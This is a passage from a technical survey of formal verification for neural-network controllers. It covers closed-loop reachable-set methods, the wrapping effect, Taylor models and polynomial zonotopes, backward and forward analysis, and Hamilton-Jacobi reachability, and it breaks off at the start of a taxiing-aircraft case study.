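The number of parameters in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers are well over a thousand times smaller than VGG16, yet the competition's winner left more than a third of their problems unsolved. Some of the VGG16 problems let only a single pixel vary, so their input sets are tiny. The transformer and CIFAR-100 problems exclude cases that a basic form of CROWN could already prove, so those scores understate how often verification succeeds. Another set of problems in the competition uses networks rewritten so that stable neurons become unstable, which makes the networks harder to verify without changing what they compute.

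The largest network in the 2026 competition was again VGG16. α,β-CROWN won again, ahead of twelve other tools. The runner-up, vibecheck, combines zonotopes, star sets and optimised linear bounds with branch and bound. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that searches for counterexamples and then applies CROWN and α-CROWN without branching, finished ninth.

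Memory also limits verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons take up about 4 gigabytes, before the verifier stores any bounds. They found that during branch and bound, the adjustable slopes of individual neurons take up more memory than the weights. Dividing the weights between two processors cut peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks and left the bounds bit-for-bit identical.

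Many networks used for control are small by comparison. A benchmark in both competitions, on the stability of a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, uses a network with 275 parameters. Bounding one evaluation of a controller that small is seldom the main difficulty.

### From one evaluation to a control loop

The competition tests networks in open loop, and Sasaki and colleagues present their exercise as its closed-loop complement. Analyzing a closed loop requires more than a tight range for each command, because the command depends on the state it acts on.

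Suppose the state is a single number *x* between −1 and 1, the controller outputs u = −0.5x, and the plant moves to x + u. The true next state is 0.5x, so the range of states halves at every step. A verifier that passes on only the range of *u* gets that range exactly right, −0.5 to 0.5, but adding it to the range of *x* gives −1.5 to 1.5. The computed set grows by half at every step, and after ten steps it extends to about ±58, while the true state is within ±0.001.

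Linear bounds avoid this because they express the command as a function of the state. If they show that *u* is within *e* of −0.5x, the next state is within *e* of 0.5x, and the computed range shrinks towards ±2e instead of growing. Li and colleagues get this benefit by treating the network and one step of the plant as a single function.

This tracks the correlation within one step, but the result is a box, which becomes the starting set for the next step. The box discards correlations between state variables, and the resulting error, known as the wrapping effect, can build up over the horizon. If the plant moves continuously between commands, the analysis must also enclose the solutions of its differential equations, and many tools use Taylor models for this.

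## Computing reachable sets of the closed loop

To analyse a control loop, a tool has to alternate between the network and the plant, because each command depends on where the previous one took the system. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, set out the procedure that most tools follow. It begins with the set of start states, X₀, and repeats three steps for every control period:

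1. Bound the network's output over the current set Xᵢ. The result is a set of possible commands, Uᵢ.
2. Enclose every motion of the plant during the period, from any state in Xᵢ and under any command in Uᵢ. This enclosure is a flowpipe.
3. Enclose the states at the end of the period. They form the next set, Xᵢ₊₁.

Together the flowpipes contain the reachable tube, and the proof succeeds if none of them overlaps the unsafe set.

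The braking car starts between 50 and 52 metres from the obstacle, at 19.5 to 20.5 m/s. Suppose step 1 shows that the network commands between 6 and 8 m/s² of braking. With the disturbance, the true deceleration is between 5.5 and 8.5 m/s². After 0.1 seconds the car is therefore between 47.98 and 50.09 metres away, at a speed between 18.65 and 19.95 m/s. These two ranges form the box X₁. The tool then bounds the network over X₁ and repeats the process, covering the five-second horizon in fifty rounds.

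Xie and Alanwar (2026) show by induction that the procedure is sound in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*. If Xᵢ contains every state the loop can be in at step i, and Xᵢ₊₁ contains everything the loop can produce from Xᵢ, then Xᵢ₊₁ contains every state the loop can be in at step i+1. The induction does not bound the size of the sets.

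For the car, step 2 is easy because the equations have an exact solution while the command is constant. Most plants have no such solution, and an ordinary numerical solver gives an estimate, not a bound. A common remedy is to guess an enclosure for the whole period and then check it. The true motion satisfies

x(t) = x(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(x(s), u) ds

where f is the right-hand side of the plant's equations. The tool puts every path inside the guessed enclosure into the right-hand side of this formula. If all the resulting paths stay inside the enclosure, so does the true motion. Otherwise the tool widens the guess or shortens the time step.

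### How the error grows

The box X₁ contains a state that no run reaches, in which the car is 47.98 metres away and travelling at 18.65 m/s. To get that close, the car must have started at 20.5 m/s and braked as weakly as possible, so it would still be travelling at 19.95 m/s. The box includes the unreachable state because it records the range of each variable but not the dependency between them.

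Losing the dependency between state and command loosens the bounds more. In the earlier loop x′ = x + u with u = −0.5x, it made the computed set grow at every step while the true set shrank.

Everett and colleagues measured this effect on a double integrator, a two-state plant in which the command sets the acceleration of a moving point. They compared how far the computed sets exceeded the true ones:

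| Method | Time (seconds) | Over-approximation error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds, network and plant separately | 0.023 | 654,556 |
| Linear bounds, network and plant together | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| The same, with the start set in 16 pieces | 0.263 | 34 |
| Semidefinite programming, network and plant together | 42.6 | 207 |
| The same, with the start set split | 670 | 12 |

Treating the network and the plant as one function cut the error about 400-fold and took no extra time. Semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation that takes more computation, gave even tighter bounds. But linear bounds with a split start set took less time and had less error than semidefinite programming without the split.

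The wrapping effect can occur even without a controller. Suppose the plant rotates the state by 45 degrees about the origin at every step. An upright square of states centered on the origin keeps its size, but after one step it stands on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide as the original square. If the tool carries that box forward, the next step rotates the larger box and wraps it again. After ten steps, the true square has rotated by 450 degrees and exactly fills its original outline, while the computed box is 32 times as wide and has 1,024 times the area. Plants that oscillate, such as pendulums, rotate their states in roughly this way.

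In *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2022) separate this shape mismatch from propagation error, the looseness of the bounds on the network and plant. In a closed loop, each error increases the other, because a larger box makes more ReLUs unstable, which loosens the bounds and enlarges the next box.

### Taylor models

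A tool can avoid much of this error by recording how the current state depends on the start state. A Taylor model does so with a polynomial p and an interval I, chosen so that

f(x) ∈ p(x) + I for every x in the region.

For example, sin x lies within 0.00026 of x − x³/6 when x is between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose a plant computes x − sin x. Bounding the two terms separately gives a range of ±0.98. With the Taylor model, the x terms cancel and leave x³/6 ± 0.00026, a range of ±0.0211. The true range is ±0.0206.

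Taylor models can be added and multiplied like ordinary polynomials. Terms above a chosen degree go into the interval, which keeps the polynomial from growing without limit. In the rotating example, each coordinate is a linear function of the two start coordinates, so the polynomial describes the turning square exactly and the tool never has to enclose it in a box.

Researchers first applied this idea to the network as a whole, as in ReachNN (2019), which fits Bernstein polynomials to the network and bounds the error of the fit. Wang and colleagues point out that such methods have to sample the network's input space, which limits them to systems with a few dimensions. ReachNN's successor, POLAR, instead passes Taylor models through the network layer by layer. The input to each neuron is then a polynomial plus an interval, and POLAR replaces the activation function with another polynomial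 whose error it can bound. POLAR-Express adds a tighter rule for ReLUs and computes the neurons of a layer in parallel. It was the fastest tool and gave the tightest sets when Wang and colleagues tested it against six others on plants with up to 12 state variables.

Wang and colleagues call this a functional over-approximation because it encloses the function that maps the start state to the current state. Tools that compute only the range of the current state can combine existing software for networks and plants. They often do well on simple problems, but their error builds up faster when the start set is large or the plant is strongly nonlinear.

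The main drawback of the functional approach is the size of the polynomials. A polynomial of degree 4 has up to 15 terms in two variables and up to 1,820 in twelve, and the tool needs one polynomial for each state variable. The interval part of a Taylor model is still a box, so if the plant rotates it and the tool re-encloses it at every step, it grows from the wrapping effect like any other box. A Taylor model therefore works well only while its interval stays small.

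### Polynomial zonotopes and the choice of polynomial

Polynomial zonotopes extend the zonotopes used for networks by also allowing powers and products of the coefficients:

c + α₁g₁ + α₁²g₂ + α₁α₂g₃ + … + β₁h₁ + β₂h₂ + …

With c = 0, g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (0, 1), the points α₁g₁ + α₁²g₂ trace an arc of a parabola, which no ordinary zonotope can match. The shared coefficients α record dependencies between state variables, and between state and command, so related terms can cancel. The separate coefficients β represent independent errors.

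Sums and products of polynomial zonotopes are also polynomial zonotopes, so a plant with polynomial equations adds no approximation error. The sigmoid and tanh functions in many controllers are not polynomials, so a tool has to replace them with polynomials and add the resulting error. Nearly all tools use a Taylor expansion for this.

Xie and Alanwar proved that using a Taylor expansion limits how wide a set can be. The expansion matches a function at one point and converges only as far as the nearest point, real or complex, where the function becomes infinite. The sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is smooth for every real x, but its denominator is zero at x = ±iπ. An expansion around zero therefore fails on sets that extend beyond ±π, where raising the degree eventually makes it worse. Making the sigmoid ten times as steep lowers the limit to about 0.31. The limit is tightest at the centre of the sigmoid,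 where a controller switches from one behaviour to another.

Chebyshev polynomials approximate a function over a whole interval instead of around one point, and have no such limit. Xie and Alanwar compared the largest errors for the sigmoid on the interval from −4 to 4:

| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 0.00000000006 |

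The gain was much smaller in closed loops. With degree-4 polynomials, the widest start set the Chebyshev version could handle was 1 to 1.67 times as wide as the Taylor version's, depending on the plant and controller. On TORA, a benchmark model of an actuated cart, the Chebyshev version succeeded with a start set about 102 times as wide as the published one, compared with 76 times for the Taylor version. At the published size, the two versions agreed to eight digits. Earlier experiments had shown a larger advantage for the Chebyshev version on some plants, but it shrank when Xie and Alanwar tightened the Taylor version's error bounds.

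Wrapping explains much of the difference between the table and the closed-loop results. Both versions put their leftover errors in a box at every step. In one family of loops, with high-degree polynomials, the computed sets blew up once this box was about one unit wide, although the true states converged to a point in simulations. Better polynomials can't remove the error from wrapping. The proofs also cover only a fixed numerical scheme that advances the plant one step at a time. Extending them to the plant's continuous motion would require a bound on that scheme's error.

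### Bounding several steps together

Another way to prevent wrapping is to skip the intermediate boxes. The state after k steps comes from applying the closed loop k times to a start state, so a tool can bound all k steps as one computation. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) call this symbolic analysis in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, and they use "concrete analysis" for the version that boxes the set after every step.

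Entesari and Fazlyab turn the closed loop into a single ReLU network when the plant's equations are linear. The plant's next state depends on the current state x as well as the command, so the network has to pass x through its layers unchanged, which it can do because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Twelve control steps then become one network twelve times as deep. Its inputs are the start states, which branch and bound can search.

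The method also reshapes the enclosing set at each step. It chooses the directions of the set's faces from the network's weights and the plant's equations, so the enclosing set can turn and stretch with the true set. On a six-state quadrotor model, the enclosing sets were still tight after twelve steps. The analysis took 214 seconds and solved 426 optimisation problems, whereas a method with a fixed box shape solves 12 per step.

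A longer symbolic computation has more unstable neurons and takes longer to solve, so tools limit how many steps they compute symbolically at once. In a 50-step problem, Akinwande and colleagues used symbolic runs of up to ten steps, each starting from the box the previous run produced. This keeps dependencies within a run but discards them between runs.

### Splitting the start set

All of these methods give tighter results on a smaller start set. A tool can therefore split the start set into pieces, analyse each separately and take the union of the results. In the double-integrator experiment, splitting the start set into 16 pieces cut the error of the linear bounds from 1,590 to 34 but took about 15 times as much computing time.

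Those 16 pieces come from dividing each of two axes into four. The same division produces 4,096 pieces with six state variables and nearly 17 million with twelve. On the six-state quadrotor, Entesari and Fazlyab stopped the computation with a uniform grid after 27 hours. A guided version of the same method finished in 19 seconds. It simulates a sample of runs, finds the piece whose computed set extends furthest beyond the simulated runs, and splits only that piece.

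Splitting is also an inefficient way to reduce wrapping. If the tool cuts the rotating square into smaller squares, each one still grows 32-fold in width over ten steps. To keep the final excess below a tenth of the original square's half-width, the tool would need about 310 pieces per side, or 96,000 in total. A zonotope needs no splitting here, because the tool can rotate its generators.

Only uncertain variables need splitting, so a plant with twelve state variables may still be manageable if only two of them are uncertain at the start. Disturbances are harder to handle by splitting, because they add new uncertainty at every step, and this remains however finely the tool divides the start set.

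### Working backward from the target

A tool can also work backwards from a target set, such as an obstacle, towards the start set. With a disturbance, a state can have several possible successors, so Akinwande and colleagues distinguish two backward sets. The may-reach set contains the states from which at least one outcome enters the target, and the must-reach set contains those from which every outcome does.

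To prove that the loop avoids an obstacle, we need an over-approximation of the may-reach set, because leaving out one dangerous state could make the proof wrong. To prove that the loop reaches a goal, we need an under-approximation of the must-reach set, because every state in it has to reach the goal.

Computing either set means finding which inputs of a network lead to given outputs. With the plant x′ = x + u and the controller u = −ReLU(x), every positive state moves to zero in one step. The backward set of the small target from −0.1 to 0.1 is therefore unbounded, because it contains every state from −0.1 upward. Everett and colleagues explain that the same ambiguity arises inside networks, because a ReLU that outputs zero may have had any negative input. Weight matrices add to it, since a controller that turns six state variables into one command gives the same command for many different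 states.

Everett and colleagues avoid inverting the network by using forward bounds on it. They first ignore the network and compute a box containing every state from which some permitted command would reach the target. Over that box, they bound the network's command between two linear functions. They then keep only the states that reach the target under every command between those bounds, which gives an under-approximation of the set of states that the network drives to the target.

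For nonlinear plants, Akinwande and colleagues bound the equations of motion above and below with piecewise linear functions. They encode these bounds and the network in a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Minimising and maximising each state variable gives a box around the may-reach set. The bounds are loose at first because they must hold over the whole operating range, so the method recomputes them over the new box and repeats. On a six-state model of an aircraft's orientation, with the smallest network, this refinement cut the box's volume about 200-fold but raised the computing time from 78 to 1,166 seconds.

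The most successful method tried for the must-reach set samples states from the outer box and tests which of them reach the target. It fits a box inside the region spanned by the successful samples, then runs forward analysis on that whole box. Only the forward analysis can prove that every state in the box reaches the target, since a state between the samples could fail to.

FABRIC combines the two directions. The forward analysis covers the first part of the horizon and the backward analysis the rest. To prove that the loop avoids an obstacle, each forward set must miss the obstacle, and the last one must also miss all the backward may-reach sets. To prove that it reaches a goal, the last forward set must lie inside the must-reach set of the goal. Akinwande and colleagues compared this with forward analysis alone, which checks both properties in a single run. These are the times for the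 largest networks they tested:

| Plant | State variables | Steps forward + backward | Forward only (seconds) | FABRIC, both properties (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 4 | 15 + 5 | 3.3 | 26 |
| Unicycle car | 4 | 47 + 3 | 2,928 | 793 |
| Aircraft orientation | 6 | 8 + 2 | 7,223 | 14,841 |

FABRIC was nearly four times as fast on the car, though only three of its 50 steps ran backward. The last steps of a long symbolic run probably take the longest, so replacing a few of them can save a lot of time. On the aircraft, FABRIC was faster when it only had to prove avoidance, taking 4,182 seconds, but proving that the aircraft reaches its goal took longer than the entire forward analysis. A combined strategy therefore has to suit the problem, and users still have to choose where the forward and backward analyses meet.

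### Controllers with memory

A recurrent network keeps hidden values from one step to the next, so its command depends on earlier states as well as the current one. A tool can unroll such a network into a feedforward one with a copy of every layer for each step, but the unrolled network grows with the horizon. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) avoid unrolling by using hybrid zonotopes.

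A hybrid zonotope has continuous coefficients that vary between −1 and 1, as in an ordinary zonotope, and binary coefficients that must equal −1 or 1. Linear equations connect the coefficients. A binary coefficient can record whether an unstable ReLU is on or off, so a single hybrid zonotope can describe all the on/off combinations that an exact star-set analysis would store as separate sets.

Zhang and Xu use it to represent pairs of a start state and the state it leads to after t steps. To get the forward set, they keep the pairs whose first member is in the start set and take the second members. To get the backward set, they keep the pairs whose second member is in the target and take the first members. Both computations use the same set of pairs, and neither requires inverting the network. The hidden values share coefficients with the start state, so the method cannot combine the memory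 of one run with the state of another.

The representation is compact, but each unstable ReLU adds one two-valued coefficient, four continuous ones and three equations. Checking whether the set meets an unsafe region then requires solving a mixed-integer program, which can take exponential time, so the user can limit the number of two-valued coefficients. Zhang and Xu rank the unstable ReLUs by the area of the triangle that would replace each one. For example, a ReLU with inputs from −1 to 3 scores 1.5. The ReLUs with the highest scores stay exact, and triangles replace the rest. Raising the limit never makes the set larger.

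Their main test is small, following two carts connected by springs and dampers, with four state variables, for five steps. By the fifth step there are nine unstable ReLUs. Allowing nine two-valued coefficients gave the exact set, and allowing only two gave a larger set containing it. The plant in this test is a recurrent network that they trained to imitate the carts, so the exact set describes that network and not the carts' equations.

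### From a finite horizon to unlimited time

A finite computation can prove safety for all time if the loop returns to states that the analysis has already covered. Suppose a tool computes X₀, X₁, … and finds that Xₘ lies inside an earlier set Xⱼ. Every state in Xⱼ leads into Xⱼ₊₁, every state there leads into Xⱼ₊₂, and so on up to Xₘ, which is inside Xⱼ. The union of the sets from Xⱼ to Xₘ₋₁ is therefore invariant. If the flowpipes up to step m avoid the unsafe set, the loop avoids it forever.

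If the plant is again x′ = x + u and the network's command is always within 0.1 of −0.5x, a state between −1 and 1 moves to one between −0.6 and 0.6. The second range lies inside the first, so one step proves that the state stays between −1 and 1 for all time. A tool that bounds x and u separately gets −1.6 to 1.6 and can never complete the proof. Wrapping also prevents this kind of proof. After two steps the rotating square covers its original area again, but the computed box is twice as wide.

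Overlap between the two sets is not enough, because a single state outside Xⱼ could lead to states outside the computed bounds. The network, equations and disturbance limits must also be the same in every period. Both sets must describe moments when the controller reads the state. In the middle of a period, the plant is still acting on an old command, so the same physical state can evolve differently.

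The containment check has to include every variable that affects the loop's future, such as the hidden values of a recurrent controller. Containment is impossible if one of these variables only ever increases, as a car's total distance travelled does. Choosing different state variables can make a proof possible. For example, the car's position can be described by its gap to the car in front, which can return to earlier values.

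If a symbolic tool bounds Xⱼ directly from the start set X₀, Xⱼ may contain spurious states whose successors the tool hasn't checked. Returning to Xⱼ then proves nothing about later steps unless the tool restarts its analysis from the whole of Xⱼ. Returning to X₀ is still sufficient, because the analysis covers every state in it.

Containment is most likely when the controller moves the state towards a set point faster than the approximation error enlarges the computed set. Wang and colleagues note that invariant sets remain hard to compute for plants with many state variables and general nonlinear equations, which is why most tools use a fixed horizon.

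## Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability covers the whole operating range at once, giving every state a number whose sign shows whether the system can avoid failure from that state. Set propagation instead starts from a chosen set of states and encloses everywhere the closed loop can go from there. The idea behind Hamilton-Jacobi reachability goes back to Rufus Isaacs's 1965 book *Differential Games*, which works out where a pursuer can catch an evader. *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) gives the standard modern formulation.

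### Turning failure into a number

The method starts with a failure function l(x), which is zero or negative in the failure set and positive everywhere else. It is usually the signed distance to the failure set, negative inside it. For the braking car, l is the distance *d* to the obstacle.

Each trajectory then gets a score, the lowest value that l takes along it:

J = min l(ξ(s)) over all times s from t to T

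Here ξ(s) is the state at time s, t is the starting time and T is the end of the horizon. The score J uses the minimum rather than the final value because a system can enter the failure set and leave it before T. Entering the failure set at any time between t and T makes J zero or negative.

The score depends on the control signal *u* and the disturbance *w*, which the method treats as opponents in a game. The value function is the score when both sides play as well as they can:

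V(x, t) = inf over γ of sup over u of J(x, t, u, γ[u])

For practical purposes, inf and sup mean minimum and maximum. The strategy γ is a rule that chooses the disturbance *w* in response to *u*. If V is positive, the controller can keep the system out of the failure set against every permitted disturbance. The states where V ≤ 0 make up the backward reachable tube, from which the disturbance can force a failure.

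The disturbance's strategy may respond to the controller's current command but can't anticipate later ones. Mitchell and colleagues chose to give the disturbance this slight advantage because it can only make the unsafe set larger. The advantage also makes the analysis pessimistic about quantities that hardly change. For example, if nobody knows how worn the brake pads are, the wear can jump from one extreme to the other at any instant in the game.

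### The equation for the value function

Suppose the car is on a slippery road where its brakes manage at most 2 m/s², and leave out the disturbance. At speed *v* it needs v²/4 metres to stop, which is 4 metres at 4 m/s. If the horizon is long enough for the car to stop, the value function is

V = d − v²/4

This is the gap that remains after full braking. At 4 m/s and 3 metres from the obstacle, V is −1, so no command can prevent the collision.

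Few systems have a formula like this, so we need an equation that V must satisfy. Over a short time δ, the lowest point of the trajectory comes either now or later. To a close approximation, then,

V(x, t) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over w of V(x + δ f(x, u, w), t + δ) }

where f is the right-hand side of the plant's equations of motion. Letting δ shrink to zero gives the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality:

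min{ ∂V/∂t + H, l(x) − V } = 0,  with V(x, T) = l(x)

H = max over u of min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w)

The gradient ∇V gives how fast V changes with each state variable. Its product with f is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. The Hamiltonian H is that rate when the controller maximizes it and the disturbance minimizes it. Neither term in the braces can be negative, and at least one must be zero. Where l − V is zero, the system is already as close to failure as it will get. Elsewhere, the closest approach is still to come, and V stays constant along the trajectory while the controller and disturbance both act optimally. At time T, no time is left, so V equals l.

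The car's formula passes this test. Its derivatives are ∂V/∂t = 0, ∂V/∂d = 1 and ∂V/∂v = −v/2, and the plant's dynamics are ḋ = −v and v̇ = −u. The Hamiltonian is therefore the maximum of −v + uv/2 over u. Full braking, u = 2, attains this maximum, which is zero, as the equation requires. The other term, l − V = v²/4, is never negative.

A shorter horizon gives a smaller tube. Under full braking from 4 m/s, the car covers 3 metres in one second, so at that speed the one-second tube extends 3 metres from the obstacle. The two-second tube extends 4 metres. The car has stopped by then, so at that speed the tube stays at 4 metres for any longer horizon, including an infinite one.

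The solution also provides a controller, because the command that attains the maximum in H is the best escape from each state. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) describes a safety filter in which a learned policy drives while the state is well outside the tube, and the escape command takes over when the policy is about to bring the state into it.

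To prove that the equation gives the right tube, Mitchell and colleagues added a hypothetical move to the game that lets the disturbance freeze the system. A game scored only at the final time would otherwise count a vehicle as safe if it drove through the obstacle and out again before the end. If the disturbance freezes the vehicle inside the obstacle, the vehicle is still there at the final time and counts as unsafe.

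The value function V may not be differentiable everywhere. If a car can swerve left or right around an obstacle, V has a kink wherever the two escapes are equally good. The theorem therefore refers to the viscosity solution, a generalised solution that is continuous and unique.

The 2005 theorem also had a gap, which *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) closes. In their counterexample, a point moves forward at a steady speed towards a single-point obstacle. The controller can push sideways with any strength up to 1, but the disturbance can only push fully left or fully right. The equation gives V = 0, which counts as unsafe, for a start directly in line with the obstacle. That start is actually safe, because the disturbance must push the point off the line and the controller can then keep it off. The theorem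 requires the velocities that the disturbance can produce to form a convex set, which includes every velocity between any two of its members. A disturbance that adds any value between −0.5 and +0.5 to the acceleration meets this condition. Hirsch and colleagues advise practitioners not to worry, and the error in the counterexample is on the cautious side.

### The best controller and the one in use

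So far V assumes the best possible driver. Suppose the car's actual controller always brakes at 1.5 m/s². From 4 m/s it needs 16/3 ≈ 5.3 metres, and its value function is d − v²/3. At a distance of 5 metres the two value functions disagree:

| | Value at 4 m/s and 5 m | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible control, 2 m/s² | +1.0 m | stops 1 metre short |
| Fixed controller, 1.5 m/s² | −0.3 m | hits the obstacle |

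The tube for the fixed controller always contains the tube for the best control, since a fixed controller can't do better than the best one. To compute it, we replace the free choice of *u* by the controller's own command π(x):

H = min over w of ∇V · f(x, π(x), w)

*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, a 2024 paper on controllers that act on camera images, defines the tube this way.

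Confusing the two tubes can lead to a false claim of safety. From a start state outside the best-control tube, some controller could avoid failure, but the trained network might not. Verifying the network therefore requires the larger tube. The smaller one suits a safety filter, because its boundary marks the last moment at which taking over can still prevent failure. The car at 5 metres is inside the larger tube but outside the smaller one, so a filter would keep it safe.

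### Solving the equation on a grid

A computer stores V at the points of a grid that covers the operating range. It sets V equal to l at time T and then works backward in small time steps. At each step it estimates the gradient of V at every point from the neighbouring values, computes H and updates V. It then keeps the smaller of the old and new values, so a state added to the tube is never removed. The time step has to shrink with the grid spacing to keep the calculation stable, so a finer grid also needs more steps.

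A major advantage of this scheme over set propagation is that the tube can have any shape, including holes and separate pieces, because the grid stores a function rather than a geometric object. No step re-encloses the tube in a box or zonotope, so the wrapping effect doesn't arise.

The grid introduces errors of its own. Mitchell and colleagues tested their solver on a pursuit game between two identical vehicles, for which theory gives points on the exact boundary of the tube. Over about 240,000 of these points, the largest error was roughly the width of one grid cell and the average was below 3 per cent of that width. They warn, however, that their scheme is designed for accuracy rather than over-approximation, and that "the error may be of either sign". The computed tube may therefore be slightly too small in places and leave out states that lead to failure.

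Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025) state in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* that the same holds for grid solvers in general. The solvers' results become exact only as the grid spacing goes to zero. At any nonzero spacing they are good estimates, but not sound bounds of the kind set propagation gives.

Weekly and Bayen compared their own solver with hj_reachability, a widely used one from Stanford, on a pursuit game with four state variables. With default settings, their tube was 7.1 to 7.5 per cent smaller. Most of the difference came from how each program extends V beyond the edge of the grid, and the rest from how much artificial smoothing each one adds. After they matched these settings, the tubes agreed to within 0.6 per cent. That agreement makes a programming mistake unlikely, but it doesn't measure the discretisation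 error, which two solvers with the same scheme share.

An accurate estimate is often good enough in practice. Mitchell and colleagues tested their reachable tubes on about 1,600 cases from recorded air traffic over northern California and Nevada. The method detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms.

### A grid method that is sound

Tabbara and colleagues get actual bounds by working with whole cells instead of points. Their method applies to plants that move in discrete steps without disturbance. For example, a car might update every 0.1 seconds by d′ = d − 0.1v and v′ = v − 0.1u. If two states differ by at most *r* in each variable, their successors under the same command differ by at most 1.1*r*. So if a cell extends 0.05 on either side of its centre, every state in it has a successor within 0.055 of the centre's successor.

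That small box of successors usually overlaps several cells. The lowest value among them gives a lower bound on V, and the highest gives an upper bound. If the lower bound for a cell is positive, a suitable controller can keep every state in the cell safe. If the controller has finitely many commands to choose from and the upper bound is zero or negative, no controller can keep any state in the cell safe. The method then splits the undecided cells and recomputes the bounds.

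Tabbara and colleagues tested this on five systems with up to five state variables. The box of successors is slightly too large at every step, much as in set propagation, so many cells can stay undecided on a coarse grid.

### What each added dimension costs

A grid with M points per axis and n state variables has Mⁿ points, and Molu, Renganathan and Cho (2026), in *HJ-Gauss*, identify the memory for them as the main obstacle to using the method on larger systems. With 101 points per axis and four bytes per number, a single copy of V takes up this much space:

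| State variables | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,201 | 41 kilobytes |
| 3 | 1.03 million | 4 megabytes |
| 4 | 104 million | 416 megabytes |
| 5 | 10.5 billion | 42 gigabytes |
| 6 | 1.06 trillion | 4.2 terabytes |

A rigid body that moves freely in space already has twelve state variables: three each for position, orientation, velocity and rotation rate.

In 2005 Mitchell and colleagues could solve problems with up to three dimensions interactively, while four or five dimensions were slow but feasible. Hardware and software have since improved greatly. On one workstation graphics processor, Weekly and Bayen solve the two-vehicle pursuit game, which has three state variables, in 9 milliseconds with 51 points per axis and 102 milliseconds with 101. With 51 points, the tube can be recomputed inside the control loop whenever the wind or the set of obstacles changes.

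Computation time already rises steeply with grid resolution in four dimensions. A pursuit game with four state variables takes 16 milliseconds at 31 points per axis but 222 milliseconds at 51. Weekly and Bayen write of the exponential growth with dimension that "we only move the constants", and they recommend decomposition or learned approximations above four dimensions.

### Splitting a system into parts

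Decomposition replaces one large grid with several small ones. Suppose a drone's horizontal and vertical motions don't affect each other, each has three state variables, and the drone must respect separate limits on both. We can solve separately for a horizontal value function V₁ and a vertical one V₂. The drone fails as soon as either motion breaks its limits, so the full value function is the smaller of V₁ and V₂. With 100 grid points per variable, this takes two grids of a million points each instead of one grid of a trillion, and the result is just as accurate.

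*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reviews a technique that extends decomposition to systems whose parts share some states, controls or disturbances. Researchers used it to compute reachable tubes for quadrotor models with six and ten state variables.

When the parts depend on each other too strongly for an exact split, we can still split them by treating the missing variable as a disturbance. This errs on the safe side, because the disturbance can behave in every way the real variable can, and in ways it can't. But the result can be very conservative. If we drop the speed from the car's state and treat it as a disturbance between 0 and 4 m/s, it can stay at 4 m/s however hard the car brakes. Over five seconds the tube then extends 20 metres from the obstacle, although the real car needs only 4 metres to stop. Bansal and colleagues describe methods that let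 the user remove some of this conservatism by doing more computation.

Learned controllers make decomposition harder. A network usually computes every command from all the state variables, so it can connect parts of the plant that were independent before. For example, a drone's horizontal position may then affect its vertical thrust.

Other methods do not use a grid. Molu and colleagues estimate V from random samples and apply this to a game with 45 state variables, though on small games their results differed from grid solutions by 3 to 20 per cent. Another approach trains a neural network to approximate V, but the approximation then needs its own certificate.

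### Putting a network into the equation

The equation for the best control assumes that the controller knows the exact state, but a robot that steers by camera has only an estimate. Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, explain that running an ordinary safety filter on that estimate isn't enough, because the true state may already be inside the tube when the estimate reaches its edge.

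Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, avoid this problem by verifying a fixed controller. They write the estimate as x + e, where *e* is a perception error within known limits. Once the controller π is fixed, only the disturbance and the perception error are free, and both count as opponents:

H = min over w and e of ∇V · f(x, π(x + e), w)

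For a simple controller we can find the worst error directly. For a neural network this minimum is hard to compute, because the command can rise and fall many times as *e* varies. Lin and colleagues therefore use a network verifier to find a lower and an upper limit on the commands that the network can give at state x under any permitted error. If U(x) is the range between those limits, then

H ≥ min over w, and over u in U(x), of ∇V · f(x, u, w)

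This treats the command as an adversarial input that can take any value in U(x). A lower Hamiltonian gives a lower value function and hence a larger tube, so a loose bound on the network makes the result more conservative but doesn't leave out dangerous states.

Suppose camera errors cause the car's network to brake at anywhere from 1.5 to 2 m/s² when the car travels at 4 m/s or less. The exact tube then extends 5.3 metres at 4 m/s. If the verifier can prove only that the braking is at least 1.4 m/s², the tube computed from that bound extends 5.7 metres.

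The range U(x) is specific to each state x, so the mismatches between state and command that loosen the bounds of box-based methods can arise here only within the perception error.

### A taxiing aircraft

In their first case study, Lin and colleagues analysed an aircraft that has to follow the centreline of a runway at 5 m/s. The state consists of the sideways distance from the centreline, the position along the runway and the heading. A neural network estimates the sideways distance and the heading from the images of a camera on the wing. A simple formula then turns the two estimates into a turning rate:

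u = tan(−0.013 × estimated distance − 0.44 × estimated heading)

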